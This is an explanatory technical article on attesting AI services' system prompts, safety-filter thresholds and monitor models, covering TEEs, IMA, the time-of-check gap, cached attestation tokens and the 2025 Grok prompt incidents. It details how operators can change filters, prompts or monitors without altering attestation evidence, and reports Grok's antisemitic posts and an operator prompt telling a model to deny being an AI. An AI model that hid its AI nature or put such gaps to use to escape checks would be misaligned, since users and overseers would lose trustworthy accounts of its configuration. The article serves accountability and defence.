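# Attesting the runtime configuration of AI systems: system prompts, filter thresholds and monitors

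## What attestation measures and what it leaves out

Remote attestation lets one computer prove to another, over a network, which software it is running. The processor hashes the software as it loads and signs the result, and the other computer checks the signature before sending anything private. AI companies have taken up the method because it could let customers send medical or legal text to a large model without trusting the company's staff or its cloud host. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft has built such a service and that OpenAI and Anthropic have similar work under way.

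How an AI service handles a request depends on data as well as programs. This data includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation), the score at which a safety filter blocks a message, and the choice of a second model to monitor the first. Operators can change all of these without changing the code. Verifying that the programs are genuine therefore doesn't show a user which prompt, filter and monitor applied to a given request, which is harder to establish.

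### Hashes, signatures and isolated hardware

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-384, a common choice in this field, yields 48 bytes. The same input always gives the same output, changing one bit gives an unrelated output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. A hash can therefore identify a disk image of many gigabytes. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, the documentation for Nitro Enclaves, lists a hash beginning 7fb5c55b for a small sample application. Anyone who rebuilds that application's image byte for byte will get the same hash.

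A digital signature needs a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder signed exactly that message. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular party. On AMD's server processors, one of the keys that can sign attestation reports comes from secrets unique to the chip. *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025), a study of cloud providers' offerings, describes how AMD certifies this key with one of its own keys, and certifies that key with its root key. A customer who has AMD's public root key can therefore check a report from a chip they have never dealt with.

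The chip also isolates software in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is an area of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, whose memory the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or change. *SoK*, a survey of 31 designs by Schneider, Masti and colleagues (2022), found no single accepted definition of a TEE, but the designs mostly aim for some mix of the same protections, including isolation while the code runs and a launch that outsiders can verify. AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX, the two technologies that come up most in AI serving, isolate a whole virtual machine with its own operating system.

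Isolation alone tells an outsider nothing about what is inside. For that the hardware takes a launch measurement, a hash of what it loads when the TEE starts. How much this hash covers varies more than the name suggests. On AMD's hardware it typically covers only the virtual firmware, the first code to run, which Eisoldt and colleagues call insufficient for judging the whole machine. An extension called measured direct boot adds the hashes of the kernel, the initial file system and the kernel's command line. Nitro covers more by default. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), a security firm's account of the format, gives the main value as:

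`PCR0 = SHA384( 48 zero bytes ‖ SHA384( kernel ‖ command line ‖ ramdisks ) )`

The sign ‖ means "followed by". The ramdisks are file archives that hold the application, its start command and any environment variables from the build (named settings that a program reads when it starts). The image also has a metadata section, which the hash does not cover.

The hardware puts the measurement into an attestation report, which it signs on request. AMD's report is 1,184 bytes long. Debian's source file *abi.go* lists 48 bytes for the measurement, 64 for report data and 32 for host data. Software inside the TEE can put anything in the report data field, while the host data comes from outside the TEE at launch.

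### From boot to the first request

Suppose an operator runs a model server in an AMD virtual machine and has published the source code and the image. Outsiders have rebuilt the image and worked out what the launch measurement should be. This expected value is the reference value, and some operators also enter it in a transparency log, a public record that makes a secret release noticeable. One attestation then goes roughly like this:

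1. The host starts the virtual machine. A security processor on the AMD chip hashes the initial contents of memory and keeps the result. The host can supply an expected hash as well, in which case the security processor aborts the boot on a mismatch, as Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* explains for the firm's Contrast product.
2. The operating system starts, and then the model server. The server generates a key pair, and the private key stays in the TEE's memory.
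3. A client connects and sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The server hashes its public key together with the nonce and hands the result to the AMD firmware as report data. The call for this is in the Linux kernel documentation's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*.
5. The firmware writes the launch measurement from step 1 next to the report data and signs the whole report.
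6. The client, or a verifier that works on its behalf, follows the certificates up to AMD's root key, compares the measurement with the reference value and recomputes the hash of key and nonce.
7. If everything matches, the client encrypts the request to the server's key and sends it.

The nonce stops an operator from recording an accurate report in March and replaying it in June from a machine with different software. The key in the report data stops an impostor from fetching a genuine report from a genuine TEE and passing it on as its own. The client also has to check that the TEE isn't running in debug mode, which opens it to inspection. This is easy on Nitro, since AWS sets every measurement to zeros in debug mode.

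The timing of verification also matters, because a check that fails after the client has sent its text comes too late to prevent a leak. In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier attested gateways for verifying only after the text is released, and they built a gateway whose client-side component holds the request back until the checks pass. Checking first need not add much delay. In a test on Nitro reported in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026), verification happened once per session and took under 5 milliseconds in 95% of cases, while the model's first byte took about 1.3 seconds to arrive.

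All this depends on trusting the hardware maker and, in practice, often the cloud company. Trail of Bits points out that Amazon owns both the Nitro signing key and the machines, and Eisoldt and colleagues found that every major cloud provider keeps control over critical parts of the trusted software. A matching measurement establishes which code is running, but not whether that code is any good. Xie and colleagues say the measurement has to be traceable to source code that someone has audited and that others can rebuild.

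For prompts and filters, the problem starts in step 5, because the signature is fresh but the measurement inside it dates from boot. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the internet standards body's architecture for remote attestation, explains that a nonce shows that the hardware signed after the client chose the nonce, but not when the measured values were generated. It adds that the machine's state can change right after it produces a report. So a server that started six weeks ago can produce a one-second-old report containing a six-week-old measurement. That is fine for a program that nobody can alter after boot, but it is no evidence about a setting that someone changed this morning.

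### What an AI service loads, and when

A request to a commercial AI service passes through several programs. A gateway identifies the customer and picks a server. A prompt assembler joins the system prompt, the earlier conversation and the new message into one text. An input filter scores the message and may block it, the main model writes an answer, and an output filter scores the answer before the user sees it. There may also be a monitor, either a classifier or a second model, which can examine more than one message. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) contrasts safety systems that judge each interaction alone with Private Safety Processing, a new system that looks for patterns across related interactions.

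Take a small service of this kind. It has a system prompt P. It has a safety classifier C, which gives every message and every draft answer a score between 0 and 1 and blocks anything at 0.80 or above. And it has a monitor model M, which reads whole conversations and raises an alarm when one looks like misuse. The operator announces all three to its users. A common way to build such a service would divide it up like this:

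| Part | In the boot image | Arrives after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Program | Routing rules and server list, from a control service |
| Prompt assembly | Program | P, from a file or database |
| Main model | Inference server | Weights, from storage; sampling settings |
| Filters | Program that compares C's score with a threshold | C's weights; the value 0.80, from an environment variable or control service |
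| Monitor | Program that passes conversations to M | M's weights, its own prompt and its alarm rule |

The split between what is measured and what is loaded later is deliberate, though the details vary between systems. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, recommends that the measured image be a generic loader with nothing specific to a particular model. The weights arrive later in encrypted form, so the same image can serve many models and rarely has to change. The guide also notes that the image cannot hold secrets, because it is normally open to everyone involved. Both reasons apply to prompts and thresholds. If the filter settings were in the image, an operator that tunes them every week would need a new image, a restart and a new reference value each time. An operator that keeps its threshold secret, so that attackers cannot aim just below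 it, could not put it in an open image.

In a working prototype by Shiina and colleagues, an agent program, the inference server vLLM and a proxy run as separate containers (packaged programs with their own files) in one TEE. The attestation covers the virtual machine's image and a container policy, which lists the hash of each container image, the start-up commands and the storage that each container may attach. This is much more than firmware, but it still allows values to be supplied from outside, and the system's proxies get some of their settings that way when they start.

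The monitor, M, is itself a large model and may well run on a different machine with its own launch measurement. In that case, a client that checks only the main server learns nothing about M unless the main server checks M's machine before passing on any conversation and the client can confirm from the source code that it does so.

### Raising the threshold

If the operator raises C's threshold from 0.80 to 0.95, a message that scores 0.88 will get an answer instead of a refusal. This may affect users more than any other change that year.

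What happens to the measurement depends entirely on where the number is stored. If the build tool wrote 0.80 into the image's environment file, as Nitro's tools can do, the number is part of the ramdisk. The ramdisk is an input to the hash, so the new image has a new measurement, and any client that still expects the old reference value will refuse to connect. But suppose the filter program fetches its threshold from a control service after launch. With measured direct boot the hardware computes

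`measurement = H( firmware, kernel, initial file system, command line )`

and the threshold does not appear among the inputs. All four are the same before and after the change, and so is the result. The client runs every check in step 6, every check passes, and the filter lets through what it used to block. Nobody has forged anything. The measured program contains an instruction to read a number and compare it with C's score, and it is carrying out that instruction. An auditor with the full source code would learn that a threshold exists and could not learn its value.

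If the operator's deployment system passes the threshold as an environment variable when it starts the container, the threshold is outside the image, but the attestation may still cover it. The deployment software in Contrast writes the hash of a container policy into the host data field, which the hardware copies into the report. A client that knows the right hash will notice a change to the threshold if the policy pins the variable to 0.80, but not if the policy accepts any value.

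A value loaded after launch can still get into the report if the measured program puts it there. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes this for proprietary weights: an open-source server loads the weights, hashes them and places the hash in the report data or another attested record. The hardware measures only the server, not the weights, so the client has to read the server's code to check that it computes the hash correctly. The same method should work for P, for the number 0.80 and for the identity of M, using either the report data or registers to which software can add hashes after launch. It relies on the program more than a launch measurement does, because the program must hash the values it really uses and must not swap them for others after reporting them.

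### Present, in force, applied

When an operator says that its prompt, filter and monitor are "attested", it could mean any of three things, some much more useful to users than others.

The weakest claim is that the configuration was present on the machine. A launch measurement over an image that contains the system prompt P and the filter threshold 0.80 is enough to support this claim, but it does not show that the configuration was used. For example, a start-up script might load the system prompt from a database and use the file in the image only if the database does not respond. The measurement would still cover P, even though the model may never receive it.

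A stronger claim is that the configuration was in force during a connection, meaning that the running server had loaded P, compared C's scores with 0.80 and sent conversations to M for as long as the client was connected. Supporting this claim requires a measured program that reports what it has loaded, ties that report to the connection's key, and then either keeps its settings fixed or closes the connection when they change. Shiina and colleagues do this for one value, the identity of the log in which their system records disclosures. Each inference server keeps that identity fixed for its lifetime and returns it over the attested connection. Without such a rule, a report made at nine o'clock is weak evidence of the configuration applied to a request at ten. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes a broader attestation that would bind hashes of the model, the sampling settings,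 the filtering policies and the serving code to a point or period in time. Nothing on that list identifies a request, so the proposal could support a claim about a connection but not one about a particular request.

The strongest claim is that the configuration was applied to this request. The previous claim does not imply this, because services make exceptions. An operator may try out a different prompt on 5% of traffic, exempt a large customer from C, or have M read one conversation in a hundred. Each of these can be an open and legitimate rule in measured code, but users still can't tell how it applied to their own message. To show them, the server would have to issue a request record, a signed statement that ties one request and its answer to the configuration that produced the answer. A signature alone is not enough. *AEX* (2026), a design for such signed records, disclaims any proof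 that hidden prompts or policy systems were absent. The signer has to be a program that handled P and C itself and whose code the user can check.

Monitors are hard to attest because one that looks for patterns across a conversation may read a message hours after the user has received the answer. A record that the server signs along with the answer can therefore at most commit the service to reviewing the message later.

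## Published prompts without proof: the Grok incidents of 2025

The easiest way for an operator to tell users what its system prompt contains is to publish it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, started doing so in May 2025, after an employee changed the prompt of its chatbot Grok without permission. In July Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X, and xAI blamed several instructions, at least one of which does not appear in the history of the prompts it had published.

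### The incidents

In February 2025, users noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt, which xAI let anyone see. The line instructed Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" (Fortune, 2025). Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed a recent hire from OpenAI. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out, and Babuschkin said this showed the system was working as it should. His claim was reasonable in this case, because people outside the company had found the line themselves.

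The second incident began on 14 May at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, when someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt of @grok, the account that replies to posts on X, according to a company statement that VentureBeat reproduced. The account began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa under posts about baseball and video games. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that this stopped within a few hours and that many of the replies were deleted. Late the next day, xAI said that the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and had bypassed code review (Newsday, 2025). The company promised stricter checks and said it would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub so that the public could review every change.

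xAI published Grok's ordinary prompts but never the altered one. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025), a study of how to detect political steering, therefore could not use the altered prompt.

Two changes in July are easy to confuse. Over the weekend of 5 and 6 July, xAI added a line to Grok's prompt telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that the behaviour appeared to stem from this update, and that xAI removed the line on 8 July.

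xAI's own account blames something else. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company updated some code upstream of the bot. In the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said the update had unexpectedly brought in a set of deprecated instructions, and that it was live for 16 hours. CNN's Hadas Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, listed the three that xAI held responsible. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human and keep things engaging, so under an extremist post it followed the extremist's lead. xAI had picked out these lines through ablations, experiments that remove one part at a time and watch what happens, according to the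 extract that Willison (2025) posted.

In May someone edited the prompt, and on 7 July a code update changed which instructions reached the model. A launch measurement would not reflect an edit like May's unless the prompt was in the boot image. It would change after an update like July's if the image contained the updated program, but it also changes with every routine release, and the new hash would not show that old instructions had come back. A hash of the instructions as the model received them would have changed both times.

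### What a repository can prove

xAI's GitHub page describes its grok-prompts repository as holding the prompts for the chat assistant and the @grok bot. The repository is good evidence that xAI published a certain text, and anyone can compare one version with the next. But nothing links those files to the text that a server places before a particular user's message.

Within two months, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people was missing from the repository's history. xAI was updating the files by hand, and he suggested updating them automatically whenever a new prompt went live. That would prevent forgotten updates, but users would still have to trust xAI, which would control the program that copied the prompts.

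The dates in such a history are weak evidence too, because whoever creates a commit (a recorded change) can set its date. Willison (2026), for example, had an AI tool turn Anthropic's published prompts into a repository with invented dates to make the changes easier to browse. The files in grok-prompts are mainly written in Jinja, a template language. A program fills in a template's blanks when it runs, so even an up-to-date file may not be the finished prompt.

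xAI did sometimes keep its published prompts up to date. On 15 July it said it had adjusted Grok 4's prompt because the model, when asked for its surname, searched the web and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme. Willison (2025) linked the announcement to the matching change on GitHub. This shows that xAI published a change it had announced, but not that every user's conversation ran under it.

A chatbot's own display of its prompt is also unreliable. After a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy would not show its prompt, Willison first thought the restriction was deliberate. He later added that it might be a display bug, and that text presented as Heavy's prompt might be the regular Grok 4 prompt, which the model may have found by searching.

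Even an accurate published prompt may be only part of what the model receives. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) collected 407 leaked, reconstructed or officially published prompts from 62 vendors. Only 31 were official, all from Anthropic, and they allowed five comparisons between a leaked prompt and the published prompt for the same Claude model.

| Average over five pairs | Published | Leaked |
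|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 3,080 | 20,215 |
| Share about safety policy | 34.5% | 8.9% |
| Share about tools and protocols | 17.1% | 57.2% |

In four pairs, between 76% and 94% of the published text's five-word sequences also appear in the leaked file; in the fifth, only 38% do. If the leaks are faithful, the published prompts are mostly genuine extracts from much longer texts. Safety text makes up a smaller share of the leaked versions, but they contain more of it, roughly 1,800 words against 1,060 in the published versions when the averages are multiplied. These figures are rough because nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the leaks and the program that sorted the text was right on 35 of 48 sample passages. Five pairs from one company are also weak evidence about the other 61 vendors.

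The instructions that operators leave unpublished can matter a great deal to users. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 3,249 instructions from 88 commercial products and judged that about 40% of the products had at least one that worked against users' interests. One such instruction told the model never to say that it was an AI language model. They propose that independent auditors review prompts confidentially before deployment and certify the good ones. That would help with prompts that companies have reason to keep secret, but the certificate would have the same weakness as the repository, because the developer could run a different prompt from the one it submitted.

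### Testing for a prompt from outside

Outsiders can still learn something without attestation, by sending a service many questions and comparing the answers statistically. Kröger and Barkett used a test called Prompt Detective, which Levin and colleagues had designed to find out whether a service was using a particular system prompt. It compares answers given under one prompt with answers given under a reference prompt:

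1. The tester asks each of *n* questions *k* times under each prompt.
2. An embedding model turns every answer into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that answers with similar meanings get similar vectors. The tester averages the vectors for each prompt, giving μ₁ and μ₂, and computes their cosine similarity, `s_obs = cos(μ₁, μ₂)`.
3. For each question, the tester pools the 2*k* answers, deals them at random into two new groups of *k*, and then recomputes the overall similarity. This happens many times.
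4. The p-value is the share of these random deals with a similarity no higher than `s_obs`. Below 0.05, the tester concludes that the prompts differ.

If the two prompts are the same, it doesn't matter which one produced which answer, so the real grouping should look like any random one. If only 3 of 1,000 random groupings separate the answers as much as the real one does, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

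Kröger and Barkett tried this on prompts they had altered themselves, with five general questions per topic. When they gave the model a religious outlook, the test was right in 95 of 100 comparisons for GPT-4o and 98 for Claude Sonnet 4. It did about as well when the altered prompt told the model to sympathise with a conspiracy theory without mentioning it. They also took Grok 4's prompt from xAI's repository and wrote a version slanted towards a conservative Christian worldview. The test got all 50 comparisons right, 37 with the altered prompt and 13 with no change. But all 37 used the same rewritten prompt, which contained several slanted instructions, so the result is weak evidence of how small a change the test could catch.

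Checking a live service against its published prompt is harder. The tester needs reference answers from the same model running under the published prompt, with nothing else added, and may have no way to get them. If the test finds no difference, the algorithm returns "Insufficient evidence", which does not confirm the prompt. If it finds a difference, the cause may be trivial, because even typos in a prompt can produce a detectable shift.

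To catch something like the May change, which was over in hours, a tester might run the test every hour. At a significance threshold of 0.05, hourly testing would produce about one false alarm a day, and a stricter threshold would make the test miss more real changes. The test also samples only the tester's own conversations, so an operator could easily escape detection by using a different prompt for 5% of users, or for one user.

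Cheaper methods make frequent checks more practical. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a monitor that sends one token (a word or piece of a word), requests one back and checks the probabilities the service reports. This was enough to detect a single step of further training. But only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned such probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need them. It finds inputs for which a tiny change to the model changes the answers a lot, and it costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only text. Both papers cite the Grok incidents as a reason to monitor services. Either method could detect a change quickly but would not identify the new instruction.

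### Why behaviour does not identify the cause

*The Invisible Editorial Layer*, published in August 2026, argues that this last limit is fundamental. A model gives every possible next token *w* a raw score, its logit *z(w)*, and converts the scores into probabilities *P(w|x)* for the current context *x*. The operator can adjust the scores before the conversion. Suppose it wants some other set of probabilities *Q(w|x)*, and *Q* uses only tokens that the model already considers possible. Then it can use

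`z′(w) = z(w) + log( Q(w|x) / P(w|x) )`

Probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the score, so the new probabilities are proportional to *P* × (*Q*/*P*), which is *Q*. If the model gives "yes" 60% and "no" 40%, adding log 1.5 to the first score and log 0.25 to the second changes the probabilities to 90% and 10%. A different model, trained to give 90% and 10% with no adjustment, would look the same from outside. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* concludes that black-box observation, which covers only inputs and outputs, cannot in general determine which layer of a system caused a behaviour.

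The proof is correct, but it covers less than the conclusion might suggest. It shows that adjusted scores can imitate anything, including the effect of a hidden prompt, so answers alone can never establish that a prompt was responsible. It does not show that a prompt can imitate any adjustment, and the paper extends its argument to prompts, retrieved documents and training only informally. Imitating another model in every context would also require computing that model's probabilities each time, which in practice could mean running that model too. According to the paper, open weights, reported probabilities or auditable code can narrow the possibilities. The paper contains no evidence that any major provider secretly adjusts scores in this way.

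In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied tests for whether a provider has swapped the advertised model for another. When they added system prompts to five unswapped models, two text-based tests wrongly reported a swap in 67% and 53% of cases. Their own test offers the model several equivalent tools, such as three calendar programs, and records which it picks. It gave a false alarm in 7% of cases and told apart all 630 pairs of different models. A well-chosen test can therefore distinguish some causes of a change in behavior. This one works because prompts rarely affect the choice of tool, but for the same reason it is nearly useless for finding out what a prompt contains.

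The July incident was a case of the attribution problem. Reporters could see Grok's posts and a recent prompt change, and reasonably connected the two. xAI, which could run experiments inside the system, attributed the posts to other instructions that had arrived by another route. The line the press suspected also appears in the later Grok 4 prompt that Kröger and Barkett copied, which suggests that xAI did not consider it the cause. xAI's explanation is more detailed than the first press accounts, but outsiders could not check it either.

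In symbols, the attestation that *The Invisible Editorial Layer* proposes is:

`R = Sign_K( H(θ), H(I), H(S), H(C), t )`

Here *H* is a hash, θ the model's weights, *I* the inference policy (the rules that adjust or filter what the model produces), *S* the sampling settings, *C* the measured serving code, *t* a time or period and *K* the signing key. The formula doesn't list the system prompt separately, so an edit like the one in May could leave *R* unchanged. The paper's second formula, for a "deployment manifest", adds hashes of the system prompt, the retrieval setup and any changes made inside the model while it runs, but omits the code and the time. An operator would need to combine the two lists and add a request record for each message.

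The paper does not specify a working system, and much would depend on what is hashed. WhatsApp's Private Processing does record prompts as hashes. For Grok, a hash of the file on GitHub would not have revealed the old instructions introduced on 7 July. To catch them, the measured program would have had to hash the prompt after the upstream code had processed it, just before it reached the model.

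## Linux file measurement and the gap between check and use

The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), a long-standing part of the Linux kernel, can hash files when programs open them. It covers much more than a launch measurement does and seems to offer what the Grok case called for. But IMA hashes files, while a safety filter uses a number in memory, which can differ from the one in the file.

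### What IMA hashes, and how a verifier reads the result

The IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts* explains that when a program opens a file, the kernel checks the file against a list of rules. If a rule applies, the kernel hashes the file's contents and adds the hash to an event log. It also sends the hash to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that most PCs contain. The chip mixes the hash into one of its registers, normally number 10, which software can add to but cannot rewrite. In a confidential virtual machine, a virtual TPM or registers in the processor can do the same job.

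IMA has no rules until the operator chooses or writes a policy. The built-in `tcb` policy, described in the IMA documentation's *IMA Policy*, covers every program the machine runs, the libraries, kernel modules and firmware it loads, and every file the root user opens for reading. It leaves out several special file systems, including tmpfs, which keeps its files in memory.

Suppose the example service keeps its threshold of 0.80 in a small file. Under this policy, IMA hashes the file if the filter program runs as root, but not if it runs as an ordinary user, which is safer. The operator could write an extra rule to measure the file, but the IMA documentation advises measuring only stable files and excluding those such as logs and databases. TPMs are slow, so frequent changes slow the machine. They also lengthen the log, which typically has about 5,000 entries after boot and can grow to 100,000,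 at around 300 bytes each. A verifier also has no approved hashes for a file that keeps changing.

That last objection is weaker for a threshold than for a database. A verifier that knows the file's format can hash all 101 versions from 0.00 to 1.00 and see which one matches. Anyone else who sees the log can do the same, which is a problem if the operator wants to keep its threshold secret.

To check a machine remotely, a verifier sends a nonce and gets back the event log and a quote, which is the TPM's signature over the register and the nonce. The verifier repeats the TPM's calculation entry by entry until its result equals the signed value. Some entries may be left over because the kernel writes to the log before it updates the register. The IMA documentation's *IMA Event Log* advises discarding them. The verifier then compares the hashes with its reference values. For the next check,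 it needs only the new entries.

The manual for Keylime, a working verifier, describes this kind of replay for boot logs and IMA logs in *Use Measured Boot*. Its default policy for boot logs accepts any contents, so an operator who keeps that policy can confirm that the log is genuine but not that the software recorded in it is acceptable.

A verifier can't tell from replaying a log whether the log is complete. In *TPMSpy*, Lacko and Švenda (2026) intercepted the traffic between virtual machines and a software TPM to see what Linux systems actually measure. They tested versions of systemd, the program that starts services on many Linux systems, from 2020 to 2025. Some of systemd's measurements were inconsistent, which prevented reliable remote attestation on those systems.

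### What the event log misses

The IMA documentation puts changes in memory out of scope. IMA hashes a file when a program first accesses it, and does not detect an attack that alters the memory afterwards. In an AI service, it also does not detect when a filter program changes its own memory through an ordinary "update settings" function.

IMA does not hash a setting that comes from a control service, because the setting never passes through a file. A database setting is stored in a file, but a hash of the whole database would change with every unrelated write.

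If one program opens a file for writing while another is reading it, IMA records a violation as an entry of all zeros, and the verifier has to decide whether to trust what follows. If the file changes while no other program has it open, IMA hashes the new version the next time a program opens it. That program may not be the filter. If it is a backup tool running as root, for example, the log lists the new version while the filter still uses the value it read at start-up. FUSE lets an ordinary program supply the contents of files, so the contents IMA hashes on opening may differ from those the filter later reads.

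By default, IMA also skips file versions it has already logged. Suppose the operator changes the setting to 0.95 on Monday, to 0.80 on Tuesday and back to 0.95 on Wednesday, all without rebooting. The log gets entries on Monday and Tuesday but not on Wednesday, so a verifier that takes the last entry as the current setting will wrongly conclude that it is 0.80.

### A change at 09:05

Here is how this could go wrong within ten minutes:

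1. At 09:00 the filter program reads 0.80 from its file, and IMA hashes the file. A client asks for a report, finds the right hash and accepts it.
2. At 09:05 the operator's control service sends the value 0.95, and the filter program overwrites the number in its memory.
3. At 09:10 the client sends a message that scores 0.88. It still accepts the report from 09:00, so it does not check again. The filter lets the message through.

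A new report at 09:10 would not have helped, because nothing had changed the register since 09:00. In other cases a new report does help, or even misleads:

| What happened at 09:05 | In force at 09:10 | Listed in the 09:00 report | Listed in a 09:10 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The control service changed the number in memory | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The filter re-read an edited file | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80, then 0.95 |
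| A backup tool read the edited file, but the filter did not | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80, then 0.95 |

The last two rows produce the same log with different thresholds in force, so no verifier could tell them apart from the log alone.

The time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) gap is the interval between measuring something and using it, in which it can change unnoticed. Security researchers have worked on this problem for over twenty years, mostly with programs rather than settings in mind.

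### Attempts to close the gap

*BIND* (Shi, Perrig and Van Doorn, 2005) proposes hashing a piece of code immediately before it runs. The programmer marks where the critical code begins and ends. At the beginning, a small trusted kernel checks the signature on the input data, hashes the code and locks the code's memory against the operating system. At the end, the kernel signs the output together with the hash and removes the lock. The recipient can then see which code produced the output, rather than which code the machine was running at some other time. The paper explains how this could protect distributed computing projects and internet routing, but reports no measurements of a working system.

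Whether BIND would cover a threshold depends on how the program stores it. BIND treats memory that cannot change after the critical code starts as part of that code, so the hash could include a fixed threshold of 0.80. It treats configuration files as outside input, which it cannot verify by itself. Shi and colleagues suggest certificates from a trusted authority for such data. They also concede that an attacker who exploits a bug in the critical code could alter the code while it runs and restore it before it finishes.

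In *TOCTOU, Traps, and Trusted Computing*, Bratus, D’Cunha and colleagues (2008) wrote a login program, let the system measure it and then changed a single byte in memory. The change turned "jump if equal" into "jump if not equal" in the password check, so the program accepted any wrong password. The measurement in the TPM stayed the same. Unloading the attack code restored the original byte, so a later measurement would not have revealed the change either. A filter that compares a score with 0.80 relies on the same kind of conditional jump.

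Their defence used Xen, software that runs virtual machines, to watch the memory that held the program's code. As soon as the system detected tampering, it added a random value to the TPM register. The register then no longer matched any reference value, so a verifier could tell that something had changed, but not what. The prototype detected all three attacks they tried, with overhead they describe as almost negligible.

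It watches only code, though, so it does not cover thresholds, which are data. For data that should stay the same after start-up, Bratus and colleagues suggested, but did not build, a seal. The program would lock that part of memory once it had finished setting itself up, and any later write would trigger a check.

A precise definition of success came later, from De Oliveira Nunes, Rattanavipanon and colleagues (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*. They describe a game in which the verifier picks a start time *t₀*, and an attacker then controls all the software on the device. At a later time *t* the verifier sends a challenge. If *AR(tᵢ)* is the content of the attested memory at time *tᵢ*, and *M* is the content the verifier expects, the attacker wins when

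`Verify(response, M) = 1, but AR(tᵢ) ≠ M for some tᵢ between t₀ and t`

A method is secure if the attacker's chance of winning is negligible. A server would fail this strict standard if its threshold had been 0.95 for even one second since *t₀* and the verifier still accepted a report for 0.80.

Measuring more often looks like the obvious solution, but the paper shows why it works badly on small devices. Measuring 4 KB of program memory takes 3.6 million processor cycles, about half a second on a typical chip. Suppose that malware needs a million cycles to arrive, do its work and delete itself. To be sure of catching it, the device can run its normal program for less than a million cycles between measurements, so the share of time left for useful work is below

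`1,000,000 / (1,000,000 + 3,600,000) = 21.7%`

Faster malware would reduce this share further.

The paper's alternative, RATA, uses extra hardware to record the time of the last write to program memory. Software cannot alter this record, and the attestation covers it. The verifier checks that the memory has the expected contents and that the last write came before *t₀*. A version for chips without a clock stores one of the verifier's challenges instead of a time. De Oliveira Nunes, Rattanavipanon and colleagues proved both versions secure under their definition if the underlying attestation system is secure. The hardware grew by less than 5%.

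RATA can even make attestation faster, because a device whose memory hasn't changed needs to attest only the short record. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) gives a time of roughly 50 ms for a chip with 8 KB of program memory, compared with 1 second for a full measurement.

RATA is designed for chips with about 64 KB of total memory, and it does not track changes to data. But a user would want to know when a threshold last changed, and a measured filter program could record that time in software.

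*PDRIMA* (Mao and Chang, 2025) brought IMA's approach inside TrustZone, the TEE on many Arm processors. It hashes applications as they load, can check them against signed reference values, and measures long-running ones again at set intervals. On a Raspberry Pi 3B+, loading a 51.1 KB application took 63 ms without the system, 80 ms with hashing, and 88 ms with hashing and checking. For applications of up to 247.7 KB, hashing added 22–28% to the loading time, and hashing with checking added 35–40%. Start-up time rose from 285 ms to 376 ms.

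This overhead is tolerable for a step that runs once per load, but it doesn't close the gap between check and use. Mao and Chang exclude time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) attacks from their threat model. The checks repeated on a timer cover only the parts of a program that should never change, so a threshold in working memory could go from 0.80 to 0.95 and every check would still pass.

### Cached reports

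Clients rely on old reports because new ones are slow to obtain. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source design for confidential AI inference, includes a prototype that ran Llama-3 8B on a machine with Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. Collecting evidence from both chips and having an outside service verify it took 2,032 ms, or 3,305 ms from a cold start. The client's own checks took 1.53 ms.

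The prototype therefore reuses the result. A gateway stores the signed statement from the verification service, called a token, for up to 300 seconds and gives it to clients that ask. Each client checks the token and then keeps using the server's key until the token expires. If *N* requests share a token, the attestation cost per request in milliseconds is

`2,032 / N + 1.53`

This comes to 21.9 ms for 100 requests and 3.6 ms for 1,000. Besides age, the saving has the drawback that the nonce in the token comes from the verification service, so a client can judge the token's freshness only by its expiry time.

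Suppose the example service ran on this system and added a hash of its current threshold to the attested data, which in *OpenPcc* contains only the server's key. The gateway gets a token at 09:04, and the operator raises the threshold to 0.95 at 09:05. A client that connects at 09:08 receives the 09:04 token, verifies it and sends its message, which is filtered at the new threshold. Clients can't detect the change until the token expires at 09:09. At the prototype's speed of 88 tokens per second, a single stream of 128-token answers would serve about 165 requests between 09:05 and 09:09.

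Shorter token lifetimes would help and would add little delay. With one-minute tokens, attestation would add about 51 ms per request in the same stream, instead of 11 ms, while each answer takes nearly 1.5 seconds to generate. A new attestation for every request would more than double the wait.

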